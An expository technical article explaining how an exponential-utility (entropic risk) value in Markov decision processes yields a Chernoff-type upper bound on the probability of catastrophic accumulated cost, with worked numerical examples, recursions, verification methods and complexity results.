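# Bounding the probability of catastrophic cost from an exponential-utility value

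## What is being bounded, and the inequality that does it

An exponential-utility value is the average of an exponential function of a decision-maker's total cost. Operations researchers have used such values since the early 1970s to choose between courses of action when rare, large losses matter more than their contribution to the average cost suggests. A short argument also converts the value into an upper limit on the probability that the total cost reaches a catastrophic level. This limit is useful because the exponential average is often easy to compute when the probability is not. However, the limit can be very loose, and its reliability depends on the accuracy of the model used to compute it.

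### The agent, its costs and the catastrophe

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that acts repeatedly under uncertainty. At each step, the agent picks an action, incurs a cost that depends on the current state and the action, and moves at random to a new state. The probabilities of that move depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks actions from what it observes. The accumulated cost, C, is the sum of the costs over one episode (one complete run of the process). C is a random variable whose distribution is determined by the policy and the starting state.

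For example, *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (Wang and Chapman, 2021) describes a city's stormwater network with automated valves. The cost is the volume of water the network will release next month into a combined sewer, which can discharge untreated wastewater into the environment. The harmful event is that this volume reaches some threshold. In general, an outcome counts as a catastrophe when the total cost C is at least the catastrophic level c, and the exceedance probability is the probability that this happens.

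The running example is a much simpler agent. Its episode has 100 steps, each of which independently costs 1 with probability 0.05 and nothing otherwise. The catastrophic level is 15. The policy is fixed and there is only one state, so we only need to consider the costs. C is the number of costly steps, and the binomial distribution gives the exact exceedance probability as about 1.36 × 10⁻⁴, or one episode in roughly 7,400. This probability would be unknown in a real problem, but here we can compare the bound with it.

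The mean accumulated cost is 5, but we can infer very little from it about the chance of reaching 15. An agent that incurs a cost of exactly 5 in every episode never reaches 15. Another agent could have the same mean by incurring 15 in one episode out of three and nothing in the rest, so that a third of its episodes are catastrophes. Wang and Chapman describe considering only the mean as a key limitation of what they call the risk-neutral paradigm.

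The mean and variance together still do not determine the probability of a catastrophic cost. In the example the variance is 4.75, which puts the catastrophic level about 4.6 standard deviations above the mean. An agent that incurs a cost of 15 in about 4.5% of its episodes and 4.525 in all the others has the same mean and variance, but more than 300 times the exceedance probability.

### The exponential moment and the entropic value

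The exponential moment gives the upper end of the distribution more weight. For a positive number θ, the risk parameter, it is

M(θ) = E[exp(θC)],

where E stands for the mean over episodes. This is the expected exponential disutility of the cost. The risk parameter has units of one over cost, so that θC is a pure number, and it sets how steeply the weight rises. At θ = 0.5 an episode that costs 15 counts e⁵, or about 148, times as much as one that costs 5.

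M(θ) is an awkward number to look at, since it is not in units of cost. Taking the natural logarithm and dividing by θ puts it back:

ρ(θ) = (1/θ) log M(θ).

This is the entropic value, also called entropic risk. Economists call it a certainty equivalent because it is the sure cost with the same exponential disutility as the random cost C.

For small θ, expanding the exponential and then the logarithm in powers of θ gives

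ρ(θ) ≈ E[C] + (θ/2) Var[C].

So ρ starts at the mean and first departs from it at a rate set by the variance. The formula is exact for a normally distributed cost, as *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan et al., 2025) notes.

At the other end, let m be the largest possible cost and q the probability of incurring it. M(θ) cannot exceed exp(θm), and it cannot fall below q exp(θm), the contribution of the very worst outcome alone. Taking logarithms and dividing by θ,

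m − (1/θ) log(1/q) ≤ ρ(θ) ≤ m,

and the left side closes in on m as θ grows. Between the two ends ρ never decreases. In the example it climbs from 5 to 100, the cost of an episode in which every single step goes wrong:

| θ | ρ(θ) | mean plus (θ/2) × variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.02 | 5.02 |
| 0.1 | 5.24 | 5.24 |
| 0.5 | 6.38 | 6.19 |
| 1 | 8.24 | 7.38 |
| 2 | 13.86 | 9.75 |
| 10 | 70.05 | 28.75 |
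| 100 | 97.00 | 242.50 |

The approximation is good up to a few tenths. Beyond that it fails badly, at first by being too low and eventually by exceeding the largest possible cost.

### From Markov's inequality to the bound

Markov's inequality limits how often a nonnegative random quantity can be large, given its mean. If Y is never negative and a is a positive number, then

Pr(Y ≥ a) ≤ E[Y]/a.

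To prove the inequality, let I equal 1 when Y ≥ a and 0 otherwise. Then Y is always at least aI. Since the mean of I is Pr(Y ≥ a), the mean of Y is at least a·Pr(Y ≥ a), and dividing by a gives Pr(Y ≥ a) ≤ E[Y]/a.

Applying the inequality directly to the accumulated cost gives a bound of 5/15, or one third. This is loose for an event of probability 0.000136, but no tighter bound follows from the mean alone, because the agent that incurs a cost of 15 in one episode out of three meets it exactly.

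The improvement comes from applying the same inequality to exp(θC) instead of C. In full:

1. Pr(C ≥ c) = Pr(exp(θC) ≥ exp(θc)), because the exponential is increasing when θ is positive, so the two events are the same event.
2. This is at most E[exp(θC)]/exp(θc), by Markov's inequality with Y = exp(θC) and a = exp(θc).
3. The numerator is M(θ), so the right side is M(θ) exp(−θc).
4. By the definition of ρ, M(θ) = exp(θρ(θ)).

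Putting the last line into the one before it gives the fixed-θ bound:

Pr(C ≥ c) ≤ exp(−θ(c − ρ(θ))).

Only the second step of the derivation is an inequality, so any slack in the bound comes from that step. The bound holds even if the costs at different steps of an episode are dependent, and it doesn't assume a particular shape for the distribution. It does require M(θ) to be finite, which is always true when both the number of steps in an episode and the cost of each step are bounded.

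The exponent is the margin, c − ρ(θ), multiplied by the risk parameter θ. The margin is how far the catastrophic level c lies above the entropic value ρ(θ), in units of cost. For a fixed θ, each additional 1/θ of margin divides the bound by e, so a larger θ makes the bound fall faster as the margin grows.

If ρ(θ) reaches c, no margin is left and the bound is 1 or more, which carries no information because every probability is at most 1. In the example, this happens when θ is about 2.16 or higher. Such a result doesn't mean the agent is in danger. At θ = 3 the entropic value is about 22.3, well past the catastrophic level, but the agent is exactly as safe as it was at θ = 0.5. A very small θ is no use either, because the margin is nearly 10 but the factor multiplying it is nearly zero. The best θ lies somewhere in between, and the smallest fixed-θ bound over all positive θ is the Chernoff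 bound. The name is also used more loosely. *The Chernoff Bound*, a set of Stanford teaching notes, compares it to a genericized trademark because it refers to a technique rather than one particular inequality.

With θ = 0.5, a single step contributes a mean exponential of 0.95 + 0.05 × e^0.5, or about 1.032436. Raising that to the hundredth power gives M(0.5) ≈ 24.34, so ρ(0.5) = 2 × log 24.34 ≈ 6.38. The margin is 15 − 6.38 = 8.62, and exp(−0.5 × 8.62) is about 0.0135.

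So the bound is 1.35%, about 25 times lower than the one third that the mean alone gives and about 100 times higher than the true probability. It is correct but very loose, and a better choice of θ than the arbitrary 0.5 narrows the gap.

The bound is guaranteed only if the calculation uses the exact ρ or a larger value. At θ = 2, for example, replacing the exact 13.86 with the mean-plus-variance figure of 9.75 gives about 0.000027, which is a fifth of the true exceedance probability and therefore not an upper bound.

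### Why an exponential

Step 2 would work with other functions. For any nonnegative, nondecreasing f with f(c) above zero, Pr(C ≥ c) is at most E[f(C)]/f(c). Squaring the cost, for instance, gives 29.75/225, or about 0.13. What sets the exponential apart is that it turns sums into products:

exp(θ(C₁ + C₂ + … + C₁₀₀)) = exp(θC₁) × exp(θC₂) × … × exp(θC₁₀₀).

When the step costs are independent, the mean of this product is the product of the means, which is why raising the single factor 1.032436 to a power was enough above. Computational Complexity's *Herman Chernoff (1923-2026)* (2026), a blog obituary that includes the derivation, attributes the exponentially small bounds to this factorisation.

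In most decision processes the steps are not independent, because an action now changes the state in which later costs arise. The product form still helps because the cost already incurred contributes a common factor that multiplies the term for future costs. A calculation can therefore work backwards from the last step, one step at a time, while keeping track of only the state. This fails with squares because (a + b)² contains the cross term 2ab, so the past cost a can't be factored out from the future cost b.

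Economists call this property constant risk aversion. An agent with an exponential disutility ranks its possible futures the same way whether it has already accumulated a cost of 10 or zero. Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026) write in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes* that the exponential is the only risk-sensitive utility function with constant local risk aversion, and that it is popular because its recursion is tractable.

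The exceedance probability lacks this property, which is the practical reason for using the exponential. How much another unit of cost matters depends on how close the total already is to 15, so an exact method for choosing the policy that minimises the exceedance probability has to track the running total along with the state. Marthe and colleagues regard this as intractable except in very simple problems, because the running total can take a great many values. Tracking it is easy in the 100-step example, where the total is a small whole number, but becomes hard when costs vary finely and the process has many states.

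### Where the method came from

The mathematics began in insurance. In *On a new limit theorem in probability theory*, Cramér (1938) asked how likely a sum of many independent random quantities, such as insurance claims, is to be very far from its mean. The central limit theorem doesn't give a useful estimate that far out. Cramér assumed that the exponential moment is finite for all parameters in some interval around zero, and found that the probability falls exponentially with the number of terms.

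Herman Chernoff arrived at the bound from statistics. His *A Measure of Asymptotic Efficiency for Tests of a Hypothesis* (1952) deals with tests that reject a hypothesis when a sum of observations falls below a cutoff, and comparing such tests requires the probabilities of rare errors. According to a tribute for his hundredth birthday in Computational Complexity (2023), Chernoff credited the proof to another statistician, Herman Rubin, and both Sergei Bernstein and Cramér had found similar bounds earlier.

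*Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Howard and Matheson, 1972) introduced exponential utility to Markov decision processes. It showed how to find the policy with the best certainty equivalent when the decision-maker's sensitivity to risk is constant. Howard and Matheson aimed to rank policies, not to bound a probability. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) traces the field's name to that paper and notes that many authors still use "risk-sensitive" as a synonym for the entropic criterion.

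### Signs and factors of two

Notation varies across these literatures. Some authors maximise rewards and others minimise costs, and a positive parameter means risk aversion in some works and risk seeking in others. The formulas above are for costs, with θ positive. Setting C = −R converts a result about a total reward R to this notation, so a return at or below a threshold T becomes a cost at or above −T.

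| Work | Exponential it averages | Sign for a risk-averse agent | θ in the notation above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marthe and colleagues | exp(βR), R a reward | β negative | −β |
| Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz | exp(−γR), R a reward | γ positive | γ |
| Wang and Chapman | exp(−θ′Z/2), Z a cost | θ′ negative | −θ′/2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | exp(γC), C a discounted cost | γ positive | γ |

The last row follows Zhang and colleagues' formula rather than their risk labels. They call positive γ "risk-seeking", but an agent that minimises the mean of exp(γC) with positive γ is averse to spread in its costs. At one point they apply the label to negative γ instead.

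The factor of two in Wang and Chapman's version is easier to miss than a sign, and missing it can make the calculated bound far too small. Their parameter value of −1 corresponds to θ = 0.5, which gives an entropic value of 6.38 in the running example. A reader who keeps the 6.38 but takes θ to be 1 gets about 0.00018 instead of the correct bound of 0.0135. A reader can catch both sign and factor-of-two mistakes with the small-θ expansion, in which ρ(θ) should exceed the mean cost by about θ/2 times the variance when θ is small and positive.

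## Computing the exponential-utility value

The fixed-θ bound requires the exponential moment M(θ), which must be computed. When the steps of an episode depend on one another, computing M(θ) requires a recursion over the states instead of raising a single factor to a power.

### Working backwards from the last step

Let k(s, a) be the cost of action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) the probability that the next state is s′, and π(a | s) the probability that the policy picks a in s. For an episode of T steps, let Wₜ(s) be the mean of exp(θ × remaining cost) when the process is in state s at the start of step t. No cost remains after the last step, so W is 1 in every state at time T + 1. For every earlier step,

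Wₜ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) exp(θk(s, a)) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Wₜ₊₁(s′).

The current cost contributes a factor, and the inner sum averages over what may follow. W₁ in the starting state equals M(θ).

This example is small enough to compute by hand. A machine is either sound or faulty, and each step has cost 0 if the machine is sound and 1 if it is faulty. Before the next step, a sound machine becomes faulty with probability 0.1, and a faulty one recovers with probability 0.5. The episode has three steps and starts with a sound machine. Setting θ = log 2, about 0.693, makes each unit of cost double the weight.

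| | Sound | Faulty |
|---|---|---|
| W₃ | 1 | 2 |
| W₂ | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 | 2 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2) = 3 |
| W₁ | 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.29 | 2 × (0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 3) = 4.1 |

So M(θ) is 1.29, and the entropic value is log 1.29 / log 2, or about 0.37, compared with a mean cost of 0.24. If a total of 2 counts as a catastrophe, the bound is 1.29/4, or about 0.32. Listing the four possible paths gives a total of 0 with probability 0.81, 1 with probability 0.14 and 2 with probability 0.05. This confirms the value of M(θ), since 0.81 + 2 × 0.14 + 4 × 0.05 = 1.29, and shows that the true probability of a catastrophe is 0.05. Over 100 steps the same machine has 2⁹⁹ paths, about 6 × 10²⁹, but the recursion computes only 200 numbers.

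The recursion also has a logarithmic form. Let Vₜ(s) = (1/θ) log Wₜ(s), the entropic value of the remaining cost. For a policy that always picks action a in state s,

Vₜ(s) = k(s, a) + (1/θ) log Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) exp(θVₜ₊₁(s′)).

The second term is the entropic value of the next state's entropic value, which is random. Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, call this the tower property. They point out that among risk measures that depend only on the distribution of the total, only the entropic one has it (counting the mean and the worst case as its two limits). The logarithmic form is also safer to program. Double-precision numbers overflow a little above e⁷⁰⁹, so the exponential form fails when θC reaches 710. In the logarithmic form, a program can avoid this by factoring the largest term out of the sum before exponentiating.

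Both forms assume that the policy depends only on the current state. If the agent remembers earlier events and acts on them, its memory has to be part of the state, which can make the table of values very large.

### When the policy is unknown

The recursion uses π(a | s), and often no reliable table of these probabilities exists. The agent may be a large neural network, or the person who needs the bound may not trust what its developer reports about it. In that case a maximum can replace the average over actions:

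Uₜ(s) = maxₐ exp(θk(s, a)) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Uₜ₊₁(s′).

An average never exceeds the maximum of the values being averaged. Applying this at each step, from the last back to the first, shows that U₁ is at least M(θ) for every policy. This includes policies that randomise or depend on the whole history, because they still choose some mixture of the available actions at each step. The bound doesn't cover an agent that can take an action missing from the model or foresee the random moves.

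Suppose that the machine's operator can also work hastily, which raises a sound machine's chance of a fault from 0.1 to 0.3. Then U₂ for the sound state is the larger of 1.1 and 1.3, and U₁ is the larger of 0.9 × 1.3 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.47 and 0.7 × 1.3 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.81. The bound rises from 0.32 to 0.45 and holds for every mix of careful and hasty work. The worst case is working hastily throughout, which gives a total of 2 with probability 0.15.

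The drawback is that U reflects the most harmful behaviour the model permits. If the catastrophic level is 15 and a single action available in the starting state has an outright cost of 15, the bound is at least 1 for every θ, however unlikely the real agent is to take that action. Removing the action through a hard limit outside the agent's control lowers the value for all policies at once.

Most published algorithms, written in cost notation, take the minimum over actions instead of the maximum. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, look for the policy with the best entropic value, as do Hau and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues. The result is correct for an agent that follows the planner's policy, but for any other agent it is a lower limit, and the bound needs an upper limit. In the machine example, the minimum gives 1.29, which is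 too small for a hasty operator.

The maximum takes little computation because the exponential's constant risk aversion applies to the worst policy too, so the worst action in a state doesn't depend on the cost already accumulated. Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues (2023), in *Entropic Risk for Turn-Based Stochastic Games*, prove more generally that in games where one player tries to raise the entropic value and the other to lower it, both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state and never randomise.

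### Costs that accumulate until the process ends

Many processes have no fixed number of steps and run until they reach an end state, after which no more cost arises. For a fixed policy the recursion then becomes a system of linear equations. Let B be the matrix whose entry for states s and s′ is the probability of moving from s to s′ multiplied by exp(θ × cost of the step), averaged over the policy's actions. Let b be the vector of the same products for moving from s to the end. The vector W of exponential moments satisfies W = b + BW, so

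W = (I − B)⁻¹b = b + Bb + B²b + …

The term Bⁿb is the contribution of episodes that end after exactly n + 1 steps. The series converges if the spectral radius of B, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. Su and colleagues prove the converse for processes that eventually end from every state. If the values of such a process are finite in all states, the spectral radius must be below 1.

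At θ = 0 the entries of B are ordinary transition probabilities, and the spectral radius is below 1 whenever the process is certain to end. If costs are nonnegative, the entries increase with θ, and the spectral radius may reach 1 at some value of θ. M(θ) is infinite for all larger values.

A process with a single state shows how early this can happen. Each step costs 1, and after each step the process continues with probability 0.9. Then

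M(θ) = 0.1e^θ / (1 − 0.9e^θ),

as long as 0.9e^θ is below 1, which means that θ is below −log 0.9, or about 0.105. The probability of a large total falls by a factor of 0.9 for each additional unit of cost, while the weight grows by a factor of e^θ, and if the weight grows faster the sum diverges. The mean total is 10. The entropic value is about 13.4 at θ = 0.05 and 30.3 at θ = 0.1, and it is infinite from about 0.105 on. The θ = 0.5 of the running example is useless here.

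A smaller θ can still give a useful bound. With a catastrophic level of 100 and θ = 0.1, the bound for this process is about 0.00094. The exact probability that the cost reaches 100 is 0.9⁹⁹, or about 0.00003.

The value can therefore be infinite even when the agent is certain to reach the goal. *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* (Liu and Koenig, 2012) gives an example with two actions, each of which reaches the goal with probability one half per attempt. One action costs 1 per attempt and the other costs 2. At θ = log 2, the exponential moment M(θ) is infinite for both, so a planner that compares the moments can't distinguish the actions, although one costs twice as much for any given number of attempts. M(θ) is finite for θ below 0.693 for the cheaper action and below 0.347 for the more expensive one.

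Two mistakes are easy to make here. The first is to trust a linear solver's answer without checking that the series converges, since the solver returns an answer even when it diverges. For the one-state process at θ = 0.2, the formula gives about −1.23, which can't be the mean of an exponential, but the error may go undetected if the program goes straight on to compute the bound. The second mistake is to stop an iterative method early. Su and colleagues start their value iteration from zero, so in cost notation the iterates for a fixed policy increase towards the true exponential moment from below. This is harmless for choosing a policy, but a bound computed from an unfinished iterate is too small.

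### Discounted costs

Much of the reinforcement learning literature discounts future costs by a factor δ between 0 and 1 per step, so the total is k₀ + δk₁ + δ²k₂ + …. If the largest cost of a step is k_max, the total can't exceed k_max/(1 − δ), even if the process never ends, so M(θ) is finite for every θ.

The recursion needs one change. After the first step the remaining total is δ times a fresh discounted total D, and exp(θδD) is the exponential of D with risk parameter δθ. The value therefore depends on the risk parameter as well as on the state. For a fixed policy with cost k(s) in state s,

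W(s, θ) = exp(θk(s)) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s) W(s′, δθ).

Hau and colleagues derive the logarithmic version, in which the risk parameter at step t is θδᵗ. This parameter shrinks towards zero as t grows, so the agent's distant future is valued at almost its mean. As a result, the best policy can change from step to step even if the process never changes.

The sequence θ, δθ, δ²θ, … is infinite, so a computer has to stop after some number of steps n and insert a value for the rest. Zhang and colleagues insert the worst case, exp(θδⁿk_max/(1 − δ)). They prove that every value computed this way is an upper bound and that the bounds decrease as n grows. Their proof is for the best policy, but the argument also works for a maximum over actions. The method overestimates the entropic value by at most δⁿk_max/(1 − δ). If δ = 0.9 and costs are at most 1, the error is below 0.1 after 44 steps.

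Hau and colleagues insert the mean instead, which is more accurate because the risk parameter is tiny after n steps. The error is at most θδ²ⁿΔ²/8, where Δ is the range of the discounted total. With θ = 0.5 and Δ = 10, 20 steps are enough for the same accuracy. But the mean is never above the entropic value, so the result can be too low. To use it in a bound, one has to add the maximum error, and for an untrusted agent the mean has to be the largest that any policy can produce.

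Some work simplifies the recursion by keeping θ constant. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, study this recursive entropic value, which in cost notation is

R(s) = k(s) + δ × (1/θ) log Σₛ′ P(s′ | s) exp(θR(s′)).

It has the advantage that a single unchanging policy is optimal, although the number of samples needed to learn it can grow exponentially with θ/(1 − δ). Mortensen and Talebi treat it as a different objective from the entropic value of the discounted total, not as an approximation to it. For a bound, what matters is which of the two is larger. The true value satisfies

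ρ(s; θ) = k(s) + δ × (1/(δθ)) log Σₛ′ P(s′ | s) exp(δθρ(s′; δθ)),

and it can never exceed R(s). The proof is by induction on the number of steps left:

1. With no steps left both values are zero. Suppose that with n steps left the true value is at most R in every state, for every risk parameter up to θ.
2. With n + 1 steps left, replace ρ(s′; δθ) on the right by R(s′). By assumption this can only raise the right side.
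3. What now follows the factor δ is the entropic value of R(s′) at risk parameter δθ. Entropic values never decrease as the risk parameter grows, so replacing δθ by θ can only raise it again.
4. The result is exactly the recursion for R. The same steps work for any starting parameter below θ, which completes the induction, and letting n grow covers a process that never ends.

Replacing ρ with R in the fixed-θ bound therefore gives a valid but somewhat looser bound. If the costs in the running example continue forever with a discount factor of 0.9, the mean discounted total is 0.5. At θ = 1, the true entropic value is about 0.66 and the recursive one is about 0.82. The bound on the probability that the discounted total reaches 3 is then 0.096 using the true value and 0.114 using the recursive one.

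These bounds all apply to the discounted total, which is smaller than the accumulated cost C if costs are nonnegative. They don't limit the probability that C itself reaches the catastrophic level. Discounting is also not equivalent to a random end, although the two give the same mean when the discount factor equals the probability of continuing. Su and colleagues compare them for a process with a cost of 0.2 per step and a discount factor of 0.9. The discounted total is always 2, so its entropic value is 2 for every θ. If the process instead ends at random, with probability 0.1 after each step, the mean is still 2, but the entropic value at θ = 0.5 is about 6.1 and the total reaches 4 in 13.5% of episodes.

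### Checking a value instead of solving for it

None of the equations above has to hold exactly. Take any nonnegative function U of the state that satisfies, for every state s and action a,

U(s) ≥ exp(θk(s, a)) [P(end | s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) U(s′)].

Then U(s) is at least M(θ) from state s, whatever the policy. For a fixed policy, the inequality is U ≥ b + BU. Repeatedly substituting it into its own right side gives U ≥ b + Bb + B²U, then U ≥ b + Bb + B²b + B³U, and so on. The last term is never negative, so U is at least every partial sum of the series for W, and hence at least W. This also proves that M(θ) is finite, without calculating the spectral radius.

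The check takes little work for the one-state process. At θ = 0.1, a proposed value of U = 21 passes because the right side is 1.10517 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 21), or about 20.998, which is less than 21. A proposed value of 20 fails because the right side is about 20.004. The exact value is about 20.67. At θ = 0.2, the condition is roughly U ≥ 0.122 + 1.099U, which no nonnegative number satisfies, consistent with M(0.2) being infinite.

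Finding a suitable U may take a lot of computation, but checking it takes only one inequality per state and action. The check doesn't depend on how U was found, so U could come from a neural network or a guess. But the inequality must hold in every state the process can reach, and testing a sample of states doesn't prove that it does.

Linear programming finds the smallest such function. Su and colleagues give a linear program for the best policy. Reversing its direction gives a program that minimises the sum of U(s) over all states subject to the inequality above. The solution is the value of the worst policy. If no U satisfies the constraints, some policy has an infinite exponential moment at that θ.

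The inequality also solves the problem of rounding. The factors exp(θk) are usually irrational, and Su and colleagues leave the effect of input errors on their algorithms to future work. For an upper bound, it is enough to round up. In an episode of fixed length, a program can round up each Wₜ(s) as it is computed and use the rounded value in the calculations for earlier steps. In a process with a random end, adding a small constant to b before solving leaves enough slack in every inequality to absorb the solver's errors. The checker can then work entirely in fractions, replacing each exponential with a slightly larger fraction.

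If the costs are whole numbers, choosing e^θ to be a fraction avoids irrational factors. In the running example, e^θ = 1.65 corresponds to a θ of about 0.501. The bound is then 1.0325¹⁰⁰/1.65¹⁵, or about 0.0134, and integer arithmetic is enough to verify it exactly.

### Totals that fall as well as rise

If costs are never negative, the running total never falls, so an episode that reaches the catastrophic level also ends at or above it. This can fail when some steps have negative costs, such as refunds or repairs. For example, if the first step of every episode costs 15 and the second costs −15, the final total is always 0 and M(θ) is 1. The fixed-θ bound for a level of 15 is then exp(−15θ), which is tiny for large θ. This bound is correct for the final total but not for the running total, which reaches 15 in every episode.

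Ville's inequality applies to a nonnegative supermartingale, a random process X₀, X₁, X₂, … whose expected next value, given everything so far, is at most its current value. Under the inequality, the probability that the process ever exceeds a level a is at most E[X₀]/a. Markov's inequality gives the same bound, but only for one fixed time.

To apply it, let Xₜ be exp(θ × cost so far) multiplied by U(current state), with U equal to 1 at the end. The one-step inequality for U is exactly the condition that makes X a supermartingale. One more requirement is that U is at least 1 in every state, so that X is at least exp(θc) whenever the running total is at least c. It follows that

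Pr(the running total ever reaches c) ≤ U(starting state) × exp(−θc).

U is automatically at least 1 when costs are nonnegative, but this lower bound must be imposed when costs can be negative. In the two-step example, the remaining cost after the first step is −15, so the exponential moment is exp(−15θ). Raising U to 1 at that point makes U at the start at least exp(15θ), and the bound becomes 1, as it should.

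The bound can be exact. Suppose a process runs forever and each step costs 1 with probability 0.4 and −1 with probability 0.6. The constant function U = 1 satisfies the one-step inequality if 0.4e^θ + 0.6e^(−θ) is at most 1, which holds for e^θ up to 1.5. The bound on the probability that the total cost ever reaches 15 is then 1.5⁻¹⁵, or about 0.0023, which equals the exact probability given by the classical gambler's ruin formula.

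This works even if the total reward never converges. Liu and Koenig describe a process whose rewards alternate between +1 and −1, so the total has no limit and its exponential utility doesn't exist. The probability that the running total ever reaches a given level is still well defined. In control engineering, Fochesato, Wang and colleagues (2025) use Ville's inequality in *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* to give guarantees that a system stays inside a safe region at every step of a finite period. They restrict the period because unbounded disturbances eventually push the system out.

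### Why the bound is easier than the probability

An exact exceedance probability can be very hard to compute, even for a fixed policy. Suppose there are 100 steps, and step i costs either kᵢ or nothing, depending on a separate fair coin flip. The probability that the total reaches c is the number of subsets of k₁, …, k₁₀₀ that add up to at least c, divided by 2¹⁰⁰. If the kᵢ are 30-digit numbers, almost every subset can have a different sum, and there is no known efficient way to count the subsets that reach c in general. By contrast, the exponential moment of the same total is a product of 100 factors, (1 + exp(θkᵢ))/2.

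Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, determined how hard it is to decide exactly whether the accumulated cost stays within a budget with at least a given probability. Costs are nonnegative integers written in binary. For decision processes, the problem is to decide whether some policy achieves that probability.

| Process | Difficulty of the exact question |
|---|---|
| Fixed policy, no state can recur | PP-complete |
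| Fixed policy, states can recur | in PSPACE, and PosSLP-hard |
| Choice of policy, no state can recur | PSPACE-complete |
| Choice of policy, states can recur | EXP-complete |

PP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast randomised procedure accepts with probability at least one half exactly when the answer is yes. It contains all of NP, so a fast algorithm for even the problem in the first row would solve every problem in NP quickly. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. PosSLP asks whether a given arithmetic circuit outputs a positive number. The problem in the last row requires exponential time in the worst case. These hardness results all depend on costs with many digits, and the difficulty does not arise for small whole-number costs like those in the running example.

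Deciding exactly whether the entropic value lies above a threshold is difficult for a different reason. A computer has to compare sums of irrational numbers, and if the two sides are extremely close, it may be unclear how many digits are enough. Baier and colleagues showed that the problem is decidable for their games if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproven statement in number theory, is true. Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti (2026) removed the need for the conjecture in *On the Existential Theory of the Reals Enriched with Integer Powers*, work first presented at a conference in 2025. Their algorithm takes at most exponential time when the probabilities, rewards and threshold are rational and the risk parameter is a fixed algebraic number (a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients).

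Approximation is much easier. Baier and colleagues compute the entropic value to any chosen accuracy in polynomial time, both for decision processes and for processes with a fixed policy, provided that θ times the reward of each step is either zero or neither very large nor very small. If these products are small whole numbers or simple fractions, and the base e is replaced by a rational number, the exact comparison also takes polynomial time.

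These results cover nonnegative rewards, which in cost notation are costs of zero or less. The exponential is then at most 1 and can't diverge. Baier and colleagues leave open the case where rewards can be negative. For an episode with a fixed number of steps T, the results can be extended to positive costs by treating k_max minus the cost of each step as a nonnegative reward. The total reward is T × k_max − C, and the entropic value of C is T × k_max minus the entropic value of that reward. This shift fails if the process ends at a random time, because T then varies from one episode to the next.

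An upper bound can be easy to compute even though the exact problem is hard, because the bound can leave open whether the probability is below a given threshold. In the running example, the bound of 0.0135 shows that the exceedance probability is below 2%, but it is too loose to show that the probability is below 0.1%, although the true figure is about 0.014%. An algorithm for the exact problem must give the correct answer for every threshold, even when that answer depends on a single subset out of 2¹⁰⁰.

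## Choosing the risk parameter and the policy

Every positive θ gives a valid upper bound on the exceedance probability, but a badly chosen θ can make the bound hundreds of times larger than necessary. For a fixed policy, the best θ is easy to find. The search is harder when the planner can also choose the policy, because the policy that minimizes the bound depends on θ.

### How the bound depends on θ

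The table gives the fixed-θ bound for the running example, where the true exceedance probability is about 0.000136.

| θ | ρ(θ) | Margin, 15 − ρ(θ) | Bound | Tilted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.24 | 9.76 | 0.38 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.38 | 8.62 | 0.0135 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 8.24 | 6.76 | 0.00116 | 12.5 |
| 1.21 | 9.19 | 5.81 | 0.00089 | 15.0 |
| 1.5 | 10.70 | 4.30 | 0.00158 | 19.1 |
| 2 | 13.86 | 1.14 | 0.10 | 28.0 |
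| 3 | 22.33 | −7.33 | above 1 | 51.4 |

The last column is the mean of C under the tilted distribution, which reweights each outcome in proportion to exp(θC). In this example, tilting leaves the steps independent and raises the probability of a costly step from 0.05 to 0.05e^θ/(0.95 + 0.05e^θ). The tilted mean indicates which episodes contribute most to the exponential moment.

At θ = 0.1, most of M(θ) comes from ordinary episodes with about five costly steps. An episode that costs 15 has only e ≈ 2.7 times the weight of one that costs 5. Catastrophic episodes therefore hardly affect the average, and the bound can't rule out that they are common.

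At θ = 2, most of M(θ) comes from episodes with totals near 28. A total of exactly 28 has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, but its weight is e⁵⁶, or about 2 × 10²⁴. These episodes contribute almost nothing to the chance of reaching 15, yet they push the bound up to 0.10. At θ = 3 the effect is stronger, and the formula gives about 3.6 billion.

### The condition for the best θ

The bound is smallest where the tilted mean equals the catastrophic level, and this holds in general. The logarithm of the bound is

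log M(θ) − θc.

The derivative of log M(θ) is E[C exp(θC)] / M(θ), which is the mean of C under the tilted distribution. So the slope of the log-bound is the tilted mean minus c. Its second derivative is the variance of C under the tilted distribution, which is never negative, so the log-bound is convex and any local minimum is the global minimum. Lorig (2026), in *An Introduction to Applied Probability and Stochastic Processes*, proves the convexity with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and derives the same condition for the best θ.

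In the running example, the tilted mean is 15 when the tilted probability of a costly step is 0.15. Solving for θ gives e^θ = 57/17, so θ is about 1.2098 and the bound is about 0.00089. This bound is 15 times smaller than the bound at θ = 0.5 but still about 6.5 times the true probability.

When no such formula exists, bisection can find the best θ by searching larger values when the tilted mean is below c and smaller values when it is above c. The backward recursion can compute the tilted mean if it tracks the derivative of each Wₜ(s) with respect to θ as well as its value.

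The search for θ doesn't need to be precise, because the log-bound is flat near its minimum. The tilted variance at the minimum is 100 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 12.75, so an error of 0.1 in θ raises the bound by a factor of about exp(12.75 × 0.1²/2), or 7%. Even θ = 1 gives a bound only 31% above the minimum.

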